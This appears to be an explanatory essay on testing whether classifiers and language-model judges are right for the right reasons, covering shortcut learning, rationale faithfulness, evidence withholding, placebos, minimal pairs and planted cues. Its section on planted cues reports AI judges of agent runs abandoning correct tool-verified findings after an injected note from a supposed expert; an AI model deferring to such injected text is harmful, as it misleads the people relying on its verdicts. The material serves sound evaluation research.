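# Testing whether a classifier is right for the right reasons

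## What it means for a correct verdict to rest on the wrong evidence

Clever Hans was a horse whose owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early 1900s, claiming he could count, read and do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and most of his answers were correct. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained that the horse watched the person asking the question and stopped tapping when that person's head moved. A machine learning classifier can likewise give the right answer by relying on something its makers never meant it to use, or by guessing, so counting its right answers is not enough to tell how it reached them.

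Pfungst found the explanation by giving Hans the same problems when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. When Pfungst showed him cards with numerals on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the answer. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were less conclusive, because in 39 of 108 nobody could tell whether Hans had looked round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans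 could not see the questioner, which made it seem that Hans did not need to.

Hans was following tiny movements that his questioners did not know they were making. After setting a problem, a questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. Twenty-six such trials gave the same result. The blinders had shown only that Hans needed to see the questioner, but these trials showed which movement he was following.

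*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes an image classifier that won a public competition but recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs.

### The terms, with one example

A *classifier* is anything that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as an image model, a language model that grades essays, or a human examiner. Its *verdict* is the category it picks, and the *label* is the category the dataset's creators recorded as correct.

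In 2018 Zech and colleagues examined a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Bell and Wang (2024) describe in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* how heat maps of the model's activity led the researchers away from the lungs to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image field. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* why this helped the model. It could identify which hospital a scan came from almost perfectly, and because pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, that was enough for a reasonably good prediction. Its performance was surprisingly low on scans from hospitals that were new to the model.

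The *intended evidence* is the features of a case that the designers want the verdict to depend on, here the signs of disease in the lungs. A *shortcut* is an unintended cue, here the token, that predicts the label in the available data but may not do so elsewhere. A *coincidental agreement* is a match between the verdict and the label when the verdict comes from a shortcut or a guess rather than the intended evidence.

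*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, defines a shortcut formally. A task maps a set of input features to a target, and the subset F_relevant contains the features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and an input feature outside F_relevant is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The definition doesn't consider the strength of the correlation, so a cue that matches the label in every case can still be spurious. Someone also has to specify the intended way to solve the task, because the data don't determine F_relevant.

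Many classifiers also give a *rationale*, a reason for the verdict. It may be a marked part of the input, such as a highlighted patch of the scan, or a written explanation. Three properties of a rationale are easy to confuse:

- *Plausibility* is the degree to which the rationale convinces a human reader.
- *Faithfulness* is the degree to which it reports what produced the verdict.
- *Coherence* is whether a written rationale implies the verdict that it accompanies.

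Suppose a model labels a scan "pneumonia" because of the token's position, and the patient does have pneumonia. If the accompanying rationale reads "dense shadow in the lower right lung", and the shadow is there, the rationale is true, plausible and coherent, but unfaithful, because the shadow did not affect the verdict. If it reads "the token is in the position used at a hospital with many pneumonia patients", it is faithful, though no physician would accept it as a diagnosis. If it reads "both lungs are clear", it is incoherent, regardless of what produced the verdict.

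The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters in practice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the program's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to look further. Helpfulness to users doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct outputs, but every highlight would be wrong about what the model had used.

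Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a pass or fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still measure faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

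### Agreement by guessing

Guessing is the simpler source of coincidental agreement, and arithmetic can estimate its size. Suppose that each case has two possible labels, that a classifier knows the answer to a share k of the cases, and that it picks at random for the rest. Half of the guesses succeed, so

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2.

An accuracy of 80% then means that k = 60%. The classifier classifies 60 cases in 100 reliably, guesses the other 40, and gets 20 of those right. So 20 of its 80 correct verdicts, or a quarter, are lucky guesses.

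With m options in place of two, a guess succeeds once in m tries, and the same steps give

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/m,

lucky share of correct verdicts = (1 − accuracy) / ((m − 1) × accuracy).

With four options and 80% accuracy, k rises to about 73%, and the lucky share of the correct verdicts falls to about 8%. The lucky share also depends on accuracy. With two options, it is two thirds at 60% accuracy and one ninth at 90%.

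The second formula follows from the odds of guessing correctly. If a classifier errs only when it guesses, and it guesses at random between two options, it will on average have as many lucky verdicts as errors. With four options, it will average one lucky verdict for every three errors. The error rate can therefore be used to estimate how many correct verdicts were lucky.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, including that guesses are spread evenly over the options. If 70% of the scans in a test set show no pneumonia, a classifier that answers "no pneumonia" when unsure will guess right more than half the time. If 70% of its guesses are right, it needs to know only a third of the cases to reach 80% accuracy, and 58% of its correct verdicts are lucky. Hans also had a favored answer. Pfungst noticed that the horse tended to tap 3 under all sorts of conditions, and he gave little weight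 to a correct answer when the answer was 3. Partial knowledge also makes the estimate less accurate. A classifier that can rule out two of four options has even odds of guessing right, although the test offers four choices. The formula also treats every error as a failed guess, so it overestimates the number of lucky verdicts when a classifier is systematically wrong about some cases.

### Agreement by shortcut

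A classifier that uses a shortcut may make no errors. In a simplified version of the X-ray example, every scan with a pneumonia shadow at the hospitals that supplied the data carries the token, and no other scan there does. Classifier A relies on the shadow and classifier B on the token.

| Scan | Found at the original hospitals? | Correct label | A (shadow) | B (token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and token | Yes | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
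| Neither | Yes | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| Shadow, no token | No | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| Token, no shadow | No | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |

A and B give the same verdict on every scan in the upper two rows, so any score that depends only on verdicts and labels is the same for both on those scans. A larger test set from the same hospitals does not help, because it only adds more scans of the same two kinds. The classifiers differ only on the lower two rows, where A is always right and B is always wrong. If a share q of the scans at a new hospital belongs to those rows, B's accuracy at that hospital is 1 − q.

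Machine-learning practice makes this situation common. Developers usually split one body of data at random into a training part and a testing part, so both come from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a small neural network trained on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could tell the objects apart: their shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars), or their position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between position and object, its performance dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position. Nothing in the training data indicated that people wanted it to use shape instead.

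In practice, spurious cues seldom match the label perfectly, but a classifier that relies on one may still outscore a classifier that uses the right evidence. Suppose that the token matches the label in 95% of the scans, while faint shadows limit even the best classifier that reads the lungs to 90% accuracy. B then scores higher than A, and a developer who selects models by test score will choose B. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models also tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. The survey separates two origins of such cues. Some correlations exist in the world, as with water birds, which spend more time on water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of one kind of bird. A better sample can remove the second kind of cue, but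 even a perfect sample would still show water birds mostly on water.

Hans's results include both sources of agreement. When the questioner knew the answer, Hans was right 98% of the time because he used a shortcut. When the questioner didn't know it, he was right 8% of the time, which Pfungst attributed to chance. If von Osten had kept asking only questions he knew the answers to, no number of further trials would have shown whether Hans was counting or watching the questioner's head.

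### Which evidence counts as intended

All of this assumes that somebody can say which features a verdict should rest on. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. In the bird example, the answer depends on the task. The lake in the background is a shortcut if the task is to tell water birds from land birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify the birds in the same photographs by habitat, the lake is the evidence and the shape of the bill is a distraction.

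Researchers do not agree on what makes a cue illegitimate. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition. In 44% of the papers the complaint was that the correlation failed to hold in new data, in 36% that the cue was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it did harm, and in 18% that a human would not have used it. Many papers contained more than one complaint. All four apply to the token on the X-rays, which is partly why it is such a clear example.

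In other cases, a cue can meet one criterion and fail another. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night sky correlate because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, but a forecaster could use one to predict the other for as long as the moon exists. Posts that mention minority groups are more likely to contain abuse, so a filter that treats the mention as a sign of abuse has learned a stable pattern, but it will also block harmless posts by and about those groups. Resemblance to human judgement is an odd requirement in medicine, where developers often want a system that does better than the physician. A requirement that a cue hold in new data must also specify which data, since no cue holds everywhere.

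The best experimental case for tolerating unintended features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They picked a new class at random for each photograph in a set, altered the pixels too slightly for a person to notice until an already trained classifier assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat" and still look exactly like a dog, so the whole collection seemed mislabelled to a human. They trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on unaltered photographs with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher version, they gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, so that the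 visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy on the unaltered photographs was still 43.7%.

People can't see the patterns behind these results, but the patterns are real signal, because they predicted the true labels of photographs that the classifier had never seen. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, for the purposes of training, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural a feature than any other that predicts equally well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own categorisations if they could recognise them. The X-ray model can be defended in a similar way. Pneumonia was more common at some of the hospitals than at others, and physicians also consider how common a disease is among their patients when they judge how likely it is.

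Such a feature helps only as long as it stays correlated with the label, and Ilyas and colleagues give definitions that make this precise. The label y is +1 or −1, and the feature is a number f(x) computed from the input x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each input. The invisible patterns are useful but not robustly useful, because someone who knows about them can reverse the correlation, so that the feature points to the wrong class while the picture looks the same. With the X-rays, a change of hospital was enough to make the feature unreliable, without any adversary.

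This reply allows some unintended cues, and it makes much of the dispute a factual question about whether the cue and the label will stay correlated wherever the classifier is used. They will for the tide and the night sky, but there is no reason to expect it for a token whose position depends on technicians' habits. The rest of the dispute depends on the classifier's purpose. A radiologist who already knows how common pneumonia is at her hospital wants to learn what the scan adds, and if the model's diagnosis merely reflects the local rate, she will count the same fact twice. The designers therefore have to state the purpose and conditions of use before anyone can test whether a verdict rests on the intended evidence.

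### What there is to find out

Once the designers have done so, four questions remain about a classifier that gives correct verdicts, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

An experimenter can test whether a verdict depends on a piece of evidence by removing that evidence. If the experimenter erases the shadow from a lung image and the model still reports pneumonia, the model did not need the shadow to reach its verdict.

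One test checks whether the model's stated reason is correct by comparing it with a *reference rationale*, a recorded reason such as a radiologist's notes. A model that bases its verdict on the token might still do well on this test if it has learned to write fluent radiology reports.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human readers cannot tell from how good an explanation looks whether the stated reason is the one the classifier used, because they are judging the explanation's plausibility. Finding out requires an experiment on the model.

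Many classifiers report a probability with the verdict or instead of it. That probability can be accurate across a group of patients without depending on the evidence about each one. If a model recognised the hospital and gave every patient there the local rate of pneumonia, say 30%, close to 30 in 100 of those patients would have the disease. But the model would give the same figure to a patient with clear lungs and a patient with a dense shadow.

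## Withholding or altering the evidence

An experimenter can remove a piece of evidence, replace it with irrelevant material, change the one fact that decides the case, or add a misleading cue and leave everything else unchanged. These tests require only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they work on a human examiner or a commercial language model as well as on a small network whose internals the experimenter can inspect.

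### Taking the evidence away

A classifier that relies on the intended evidence should have nothing to go on once that evidence is gone. If it may abstain, it should abstain. If it has to pick a category, its accuracy should fall to the base rate, which is the share of the most common label. Removing the intended evidence rarely removes all information, though. Let r be whatever remains of the input, and P(y | r) the probability of label y given r. The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is then

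the average over all cases of max_y P(y | r).

When the evidence is withheld, the classifier's accuracy equals the base rate if the rest of the input is unrelated to the label. Any accuracy above the base rate comes from other cues or from facts about the case that the classifier already had.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, ran this test on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. A language model acting as the judge read each claim with a packet of short passages and classified it as "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". Normally the packet mixed passages that annotators had collected for the claim with passages written for other claims. In the withheld condition, it held only passages written for other claims, which the researchers picked for their word overlap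 with the claim being judged. The expected answer there was "not enough information". The packet kept its usual size and format, so its appearance did not reveal that the evidence was missing.

A judge with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and a judge of the same family with 27 billion decided 21. The reference label matched 27 of the smaller judge's verdicts and 17 of the larger judge's, so scoring by label would have counted 44 unsupported verdicts as successes. It would also have penalised a judge that gave the sound response, "not enough information", every time, because the annotators had recorded that verdict for only 45 claims.

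Blind guessing does not explain so many matches. "Supported" and "refuted" each made up 35% of the labels, so verdicts of either kind given without regard to the claims would have matched about 15 times in 43 and 7 times in 21. The judges may have remembered the published fact-checks, or a passage written for another claim may have happened to be relevant to the one being judged. Pavlíček and colleagues allow for both possibilities, so they don't treat the 43 and the 21 as clean error counts. Still, on 33 of its 43 claims the smaller judge returned the same verdict with the annotated passages as without them, so it could reach those verdicts without the evidence the designers had supplied.

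A judge that never decides anything would score zero in the withheld condition, so a low count there does not prove that a judge is sound. The larger judge was reluctant to decide even with the annotated passages in the packet. It decided 146 claims, compared with 203 for the smaller judge, and recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72. Withholding the passages cut the larger judge's decisions by 86%, from 146 to 21, and the smaller judge's by 79%, from 203 to 43. These percentages are much closer than the final counts suggest. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models did not distinguish the two situations and differed mainly in how readily they decided.

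The parts of the input that remain can also affect the result. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested a judge on spotting false answers without the background text. It flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when it was given the question and the answer, but only 20% when it was given the answer alone. They suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and compare the given one with it, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

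Withholding evidence can show that a classifier depends on it, even when there are no trusted labels. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the official grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer, so the judges were using both documents. However, high agreement doesn't establish that the grades were correct. Three human examiners who had every document reached only 0.36, mostly because they disagreed on a point the regulation didn't cover.

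### Partial-input baselines

A developer can also apply the withholding test to a dataset by training a new classifier on only part of each input. If this partial-input baseline does well, the labels are predictable without the withheld part. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, where a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label.

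Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that a simple text classifier trained on hypotheses alone could do well. This was possible because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, often using a negation for the contradiction and adding a purpose for the neutral sentence. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction was that she is *not* taking money for her sticks, and the neutral sentence was that she sells them to help provide for her family. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction. Having language models write the data does not help, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language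 Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on model-written sentences.

Many researchers took such results as a reason to discount models trained on the full pairs. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that the baseline shows only that the dataset permits shortcuts. A model trained on full pairs may still learn the task, even though one that never sees the premises has to rely on shortcuts. On SNLI, the standard inference dataset, the language model RoBERTa reached 70% accuracy when they trained it on hypotheses alone, compared with 91% on full pairs.

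They then tested the full-pair model directly. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. One hypothesis described a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have given the same label as before. Across 300 such edits, RoBERTa gave the new label 73% of the time, so it was using the premise in most cases. When the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, however, it was right in only 42% of 50 cases.

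The defence therefore holds for this model in most cases, but not for models in general. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) examined the same question on other tasks and found that models given the full input may still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

A more recent benchmark shows that a dataset can permit a shortcut that a model does not fully use. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined tests in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's work and names the step that caused a failure. The judge is supposed to compare steps and notice, for instance, that the agent declares a book ready to be placed when an earlier step had noted that the book was missing. On 311 logs from an agent called ALFAgent, a word-counting classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty one every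 time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 58.8% of them, so it was evidently not making full use of the cue available within single steps.

A weak partial-input baseline proves even less than a strong one, because some shortcuts need both parts of the input. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a model the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. In the training data, hypotheses about a crying boy tended to be contradictions when that noun was "camera", since children in photo captions smile at cameras. With the extra noun, the model correctly classified test pairs that a hypothesis-only model got wrong, without comparing the meanings of the two sentences. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, therefore cautions that near-chance results on partial input do not show that a dataset is free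 of cues.

### Irrelevant evidence as a placebo

Supplying evidence adds information about the case, but it also makes the input longer and signals to the classifier that there is something to find. To separate these effects, the experimenter runs each case with no evidence, with the right evidence, and with a placebo, which is material of the same kind and length from another case. A sound classifier should do no better with the placebo than with no evidence.

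Kumar and colleagues did this with a judge that looked for errors in answers written from retrieved documents. Human annotators had already marked the errors.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Marked errors it found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

In the middle column, the wrong source gave almost half the benefit of the right one. This happened because the judge's complaints covered more of the text when it had an irrelevant document to compare against (last column), and some of the extra complaints fell on real errors. Only the right source raised the hits while lowering the false alarms. The absolute figures are less reliable than this pattern, because Kumar and colleagues pooled the complaints from three runs and used a small language model to decide whether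 a complaint had located a marked error.

A placebo passage can mislead if it turns out to be relevant to the claim. Sharing words with the claim makes a passage look plausible, but it also makes accidental connections likely. One claim in the fact-checking study was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Its withheld packet included a passage, written for an unrelated story, about a prank website named React 365. Both single judges abstained. A more elaborate procedure, in which the 9-billion-parameter model proposed quotations and then audited them, returned "refuted" on the ground that the claim came from a prank website.

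A placebo text can make a model less accurate than no text at all. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had two language models answer questions. The models were right 32% and 45% of the time with no background text, 20% each with text belonging to another question, and above 92% each with the right text. Comparing the right text with the wrong text therefore exaggerates how much the right text helps, and a run with no text is needed to correct for this.

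### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one feature. The classifier's verdict must change if that feature decides the label and stay the same otherwise. The pneumonia model should give different verdicts on a scan with the shadow and the same scan without it, but the same verdict on two scans that differ only in the position of the metal token. Similarly, a safety detector should give different verdicts on a harmful prompt and a nearly identical harmless one.

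A test needs both pairs in which the verdict should stay the same and pairs in which it should flip. A classifier that always answers "pneumonia" passes every pair of the first kind, and one that reacts to any change can pass many of the second.

The score should be the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both inputs right, because accuracy over single inputs doesn't show how the errors are distributed among pairs. For example, if a test has 100 pairs whose members have different labels, 80% accuracy means 160 of the 200 inputs are right and 40 are wrong. The classifier gets 80 pairs fully right if the errors come two to a pair, but only 60 if each error is in a different pair. In general, at accuracy a, the share of fully correct pairs lies between 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and a.

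The ends of this range describe very different classifiers. Suppose a model responds correctly to the decisive fact in 60 of the pairs and is insensitive to it in the other 40. It gives both members of each of those 40 pairs the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right, and it ends up with 160 correct inputs and 60 correct pairs. A model with 80 correct pairs has both members wrong in each of the other 20, so its verdict changed within every pair, but in the wrong direction in those 20. Guessing falls in between. If a model classifies 60 pairs correctly and guesses at random on each remaining input, about a quarter of the other 40 pairs will be correct by chance, for a total of about 70.

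A *contrast set* extends the idea to several small edits of one original. The classifier passes a set only if it classifies every member correctly, so the share of sets it passes can fall further below its accuracy. If each set has four members and accuracy is 80%, the classifier can pass anywhere from 20% to 80% of the sets.

Experimenters often report the change in accuracy after an edit that should not affect the verdict. Xu and Gao had a language model reword the faulty step in each log without changing its claims. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, both within sampling error, so neither judge seemed to depend on the wording. But the change in accuracy is a net figure, so verdicts that flip from wrong to right cancel out those that flip from right to wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single reading by their smaller judge with the majority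 verdict of five readings in which only the order of the passages varied. The majority was right on ten more of the 300 claims, but 24 verdicts (8%) had flipped, 17 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. A flip rate after a meaningful edit means little unless it exceeds the rate from changes that shouldn't matter.

Pairs also test only the facts that an editor thought of changing, and the edits can introduce new shortcuts. If every edited premise contained a "not", a classifier could learn to recognise the edited member by that word. A small edit that seems decisive to its writer may also leave the correct label uncertain, in which case an unchanged prediction is not an error.

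### Cases where the cue and the label disagree

Some cases separate the cue from the intended evidence without any editing. In the water-bird example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a land bird photographed in front of a lake shows whether the classifier relies on the bird or the background.

Label and background together define four groups of pictures. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any of them:

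worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct verdicts in g / cases in g).

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of two kinds of bird, with 950 showing a bird in its usual surroundings and 50 in unusual ones, 25 for each kind. A classifier that is right on 98% of the usual pictures and 40% of the unusual pictures of each kind has an overall accuracy of about 95%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, which is worse than random guessing and a strong sign that it relies on the background. A sound classifier would have roughly equal accuracy in all four groups, unless the unusual pictures are harder for some other reason, such as poor contrast between a brown bird and a muddy shore.

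The measure is imprecise when the smallest group contains few pictures. If 10 of 25 verdicts are correct, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. Picking the lowest of several uncertain figures also makes the result too low on average. One remedy is a balanced test set, built so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The measure also requires someone to have recorded the cue for every picture, which means they must already have suspected it.

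When nobody has recorded the cue, a partial-input baseline can find the relevant cases. Xu and Gao run such a baseline on every case and then measure the judge's accuracy on only the cases the baseline got wrong, which they call *residual accuracy*. GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier that saw one step at a time were each right on 82 of 163 failed agent runs from the AFTraj benchmark. But they were both right on only 36 of the runs, and GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed. Its residual accuracy of 57% was slightly above its overall accuracy of 50%, so it can't have been relying heavily on the classifier's cue.

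### Planting a misleading cue

In the last of the four tests, the experimenter leaves the evidence complete and adds a cue that points to the wrong verdict. A sound classifier should not move. The usual measure is the *harmful flip rate*:

harmful flip rate = cases right without the cue and wrong with it / cases right without the cue.

Restricting the count to cases that the classifier got right on its own removes those it could not solve anyway.

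Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, applied the test to judges that can use tools. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, and they could run code, query the database or open the files the agent had left behind. Automatic checks supplied the correct labels. Each judge first assessed each run three times without a cue, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and took the majority of three more assessments. The counts below are summed over the study's five sets of tasks.

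| Judge | Right without the note | Of those, wrong with it | Wrong without the note | Of those, right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 232 | 150 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 289 | 120 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 273 | 126 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 247 | 81 (33%) |

Without the note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four at 76%. If it received a note only where the note was false, its accuracy would drop to 47%, the lowest of the four. Flip rates varied far more across individual combinations of judge and task set than across the totals, from 10 flips in 393 for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 36 in 47 (77%) for Qwen3 on database tasks. The highest rate is well above the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract.

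In one case a judge had to check whether an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. It queried the database, found all 200 and noted that the evidence strongly indicated success. Then it deferred to the expert and failed the run. A panel of three language models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, reviewed the flips and put 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus 4.7's in this category, where the judge reaches the right conclusion and abandons it. So a judge can collect the intended evidence and still give a verdict that does not rest on it. (Whether its written explanation admits to the cue is a separate matter.)

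A judge that copied every note would score 100% in both columns, because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict is true. The right-hand column alone therefore doesn't show that the note also did good. The reviewing models attributed only about a third of the helpful flips to a new check that the note had prompted.

Harmful flip rates include some noise. If a judge decides a case almost at random, the case enters the count whenever the first verdict happens to be right, and the second verdict will then be wrong about half the time even without a cue. Taking the majority of three runs makes verdicts more stable when the judge favors one answer, but not when it is evenly split. A repeat run without the cue would show how many flips to expect from noise alone. In a related experiment, Brown and colleagues compared their notes with filler text of the same length. A note that named a source but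 made no claim had about the same effect as the filler, so the claim itself was influencing the judge.

The rate also depends on the wording of the cue. The average harmful flip rate over all combinations of judge and task set was 31% when the note came from a confident expert, and 11% when it came from someone who had only skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished. Giving weight to an expert's finding is not obviously a mistake, since the judge could not tell that the note carried no information about the run. Deference counts as a failure here because people give a judge tools so that its verdict will rest on what it finds with them. A designer who wanted the judge to combine its own findings with earlier reviews would have to measure how often those reviews are right, and then test whether the judge gives them too much weight.

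### Separating the effect of the evidence from the effect of the edit

An edited input may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A chest X-ray with a grey rectangle over the shadow does not look like a scan of a healthy lung, so the classifier's output may change because of the rectangle rather than the missing shadow. The same objection applies to any test that alters the input, including deleting the words a rationale highlights or shuffling the frames of a video. Experimenters can control for this by making edits of a similar size that leave the evidence or cue in place, or by giving the same edited inputs to a classifier that cannot be using that evidence or cue.

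Xu and Gao both withheld and altered evidence. In the ALFAgent logs, the faulty step can be identified by its wording, but also by where the agent's written reasoning stops. The benchmark's makers created each failure by inserting an instruction at one step, and as a side effect the reasoning ends there. Picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 logs. Xu and Gao trained four judges on the benchmark's labels, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, and all four scored between 99.7% and 100%. Then they had a language model write plausible reasoning for the blank steps, so that the reasoning continued to the end of the log while the error stayed at the same step. The smaller judges' scores fell by 98 and 99 percentage points, and the larger judges' scores fell by 36 and 31.

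Some of that loss could have come from the extra text. But with the same text added, GPT-4.1 lost only 4 points, Claude Sonnet 5 only 9, and the 8-billion model less than 5 before its training on the labels. The word-counting classifier, which processes one step at a time and can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points. If the text alone accounts for 9 points, that leaves at least 22 attributable to the missing cue, even for the judge that lost least. The researchers also added a stock sentence to every step before the error, which altered the input but preserved the cue. The two trained judges they tested this way lost nothing.

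The experiment also shows that planting or moving a cue can fail to expose a shortcut. For each trained judge, at most 8% of the answers moved to the new last step, and most wrong answers fell somewhere between the error and the end of the log. Counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the shortcut, even though the judges could barely do the task without the cue in its original place.

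Edits that are meant to change the label need other checks. In Srikanth and Rudinger's study, one author rewrote the premises and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the old label or the intended one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. They also ran a word-counting model on the edited pairs to see whether the rewriting had left words that gave away the label. It was right on 16%, so word patterns learned from the original data could not explain RoBERTa's 73%.

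Natural cases in which the cue fails avoid the objection, but there may be few or none. Only one of the 311 ALFAgent logs contains reasoning that does not stop at the error.

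## Testing whether a model uses order and dates

Some classifications should depend on when things happened. A film of a door opening can contain exactly the same frames as a film of it closing, so a classifier can tell them apart only by the order of the frames. A forecast should be based on what people knew before the outcome, so anyone who tests a forecaster on past events has to withhold later information. In both cases, the experimenter can change the timing of the evidence without changing its content.

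### Why a model may ignore change over time

Video models usually have a component that compares frames, such as a filter that spans several neighbouring frames and responds to motion. This component may contribute nothing if the model can get the answer without it. *Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) points out that in Kinetics, a large collection of clips of human actions, one frame is often enough to recognise someone playing a trumpet or brushing their teeth. A network trained on such clips gains little by learning to follow motion. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. A model asked whether a cook cracked an egg before or after frying it can answer without the video, because eggs are normally cracked first.

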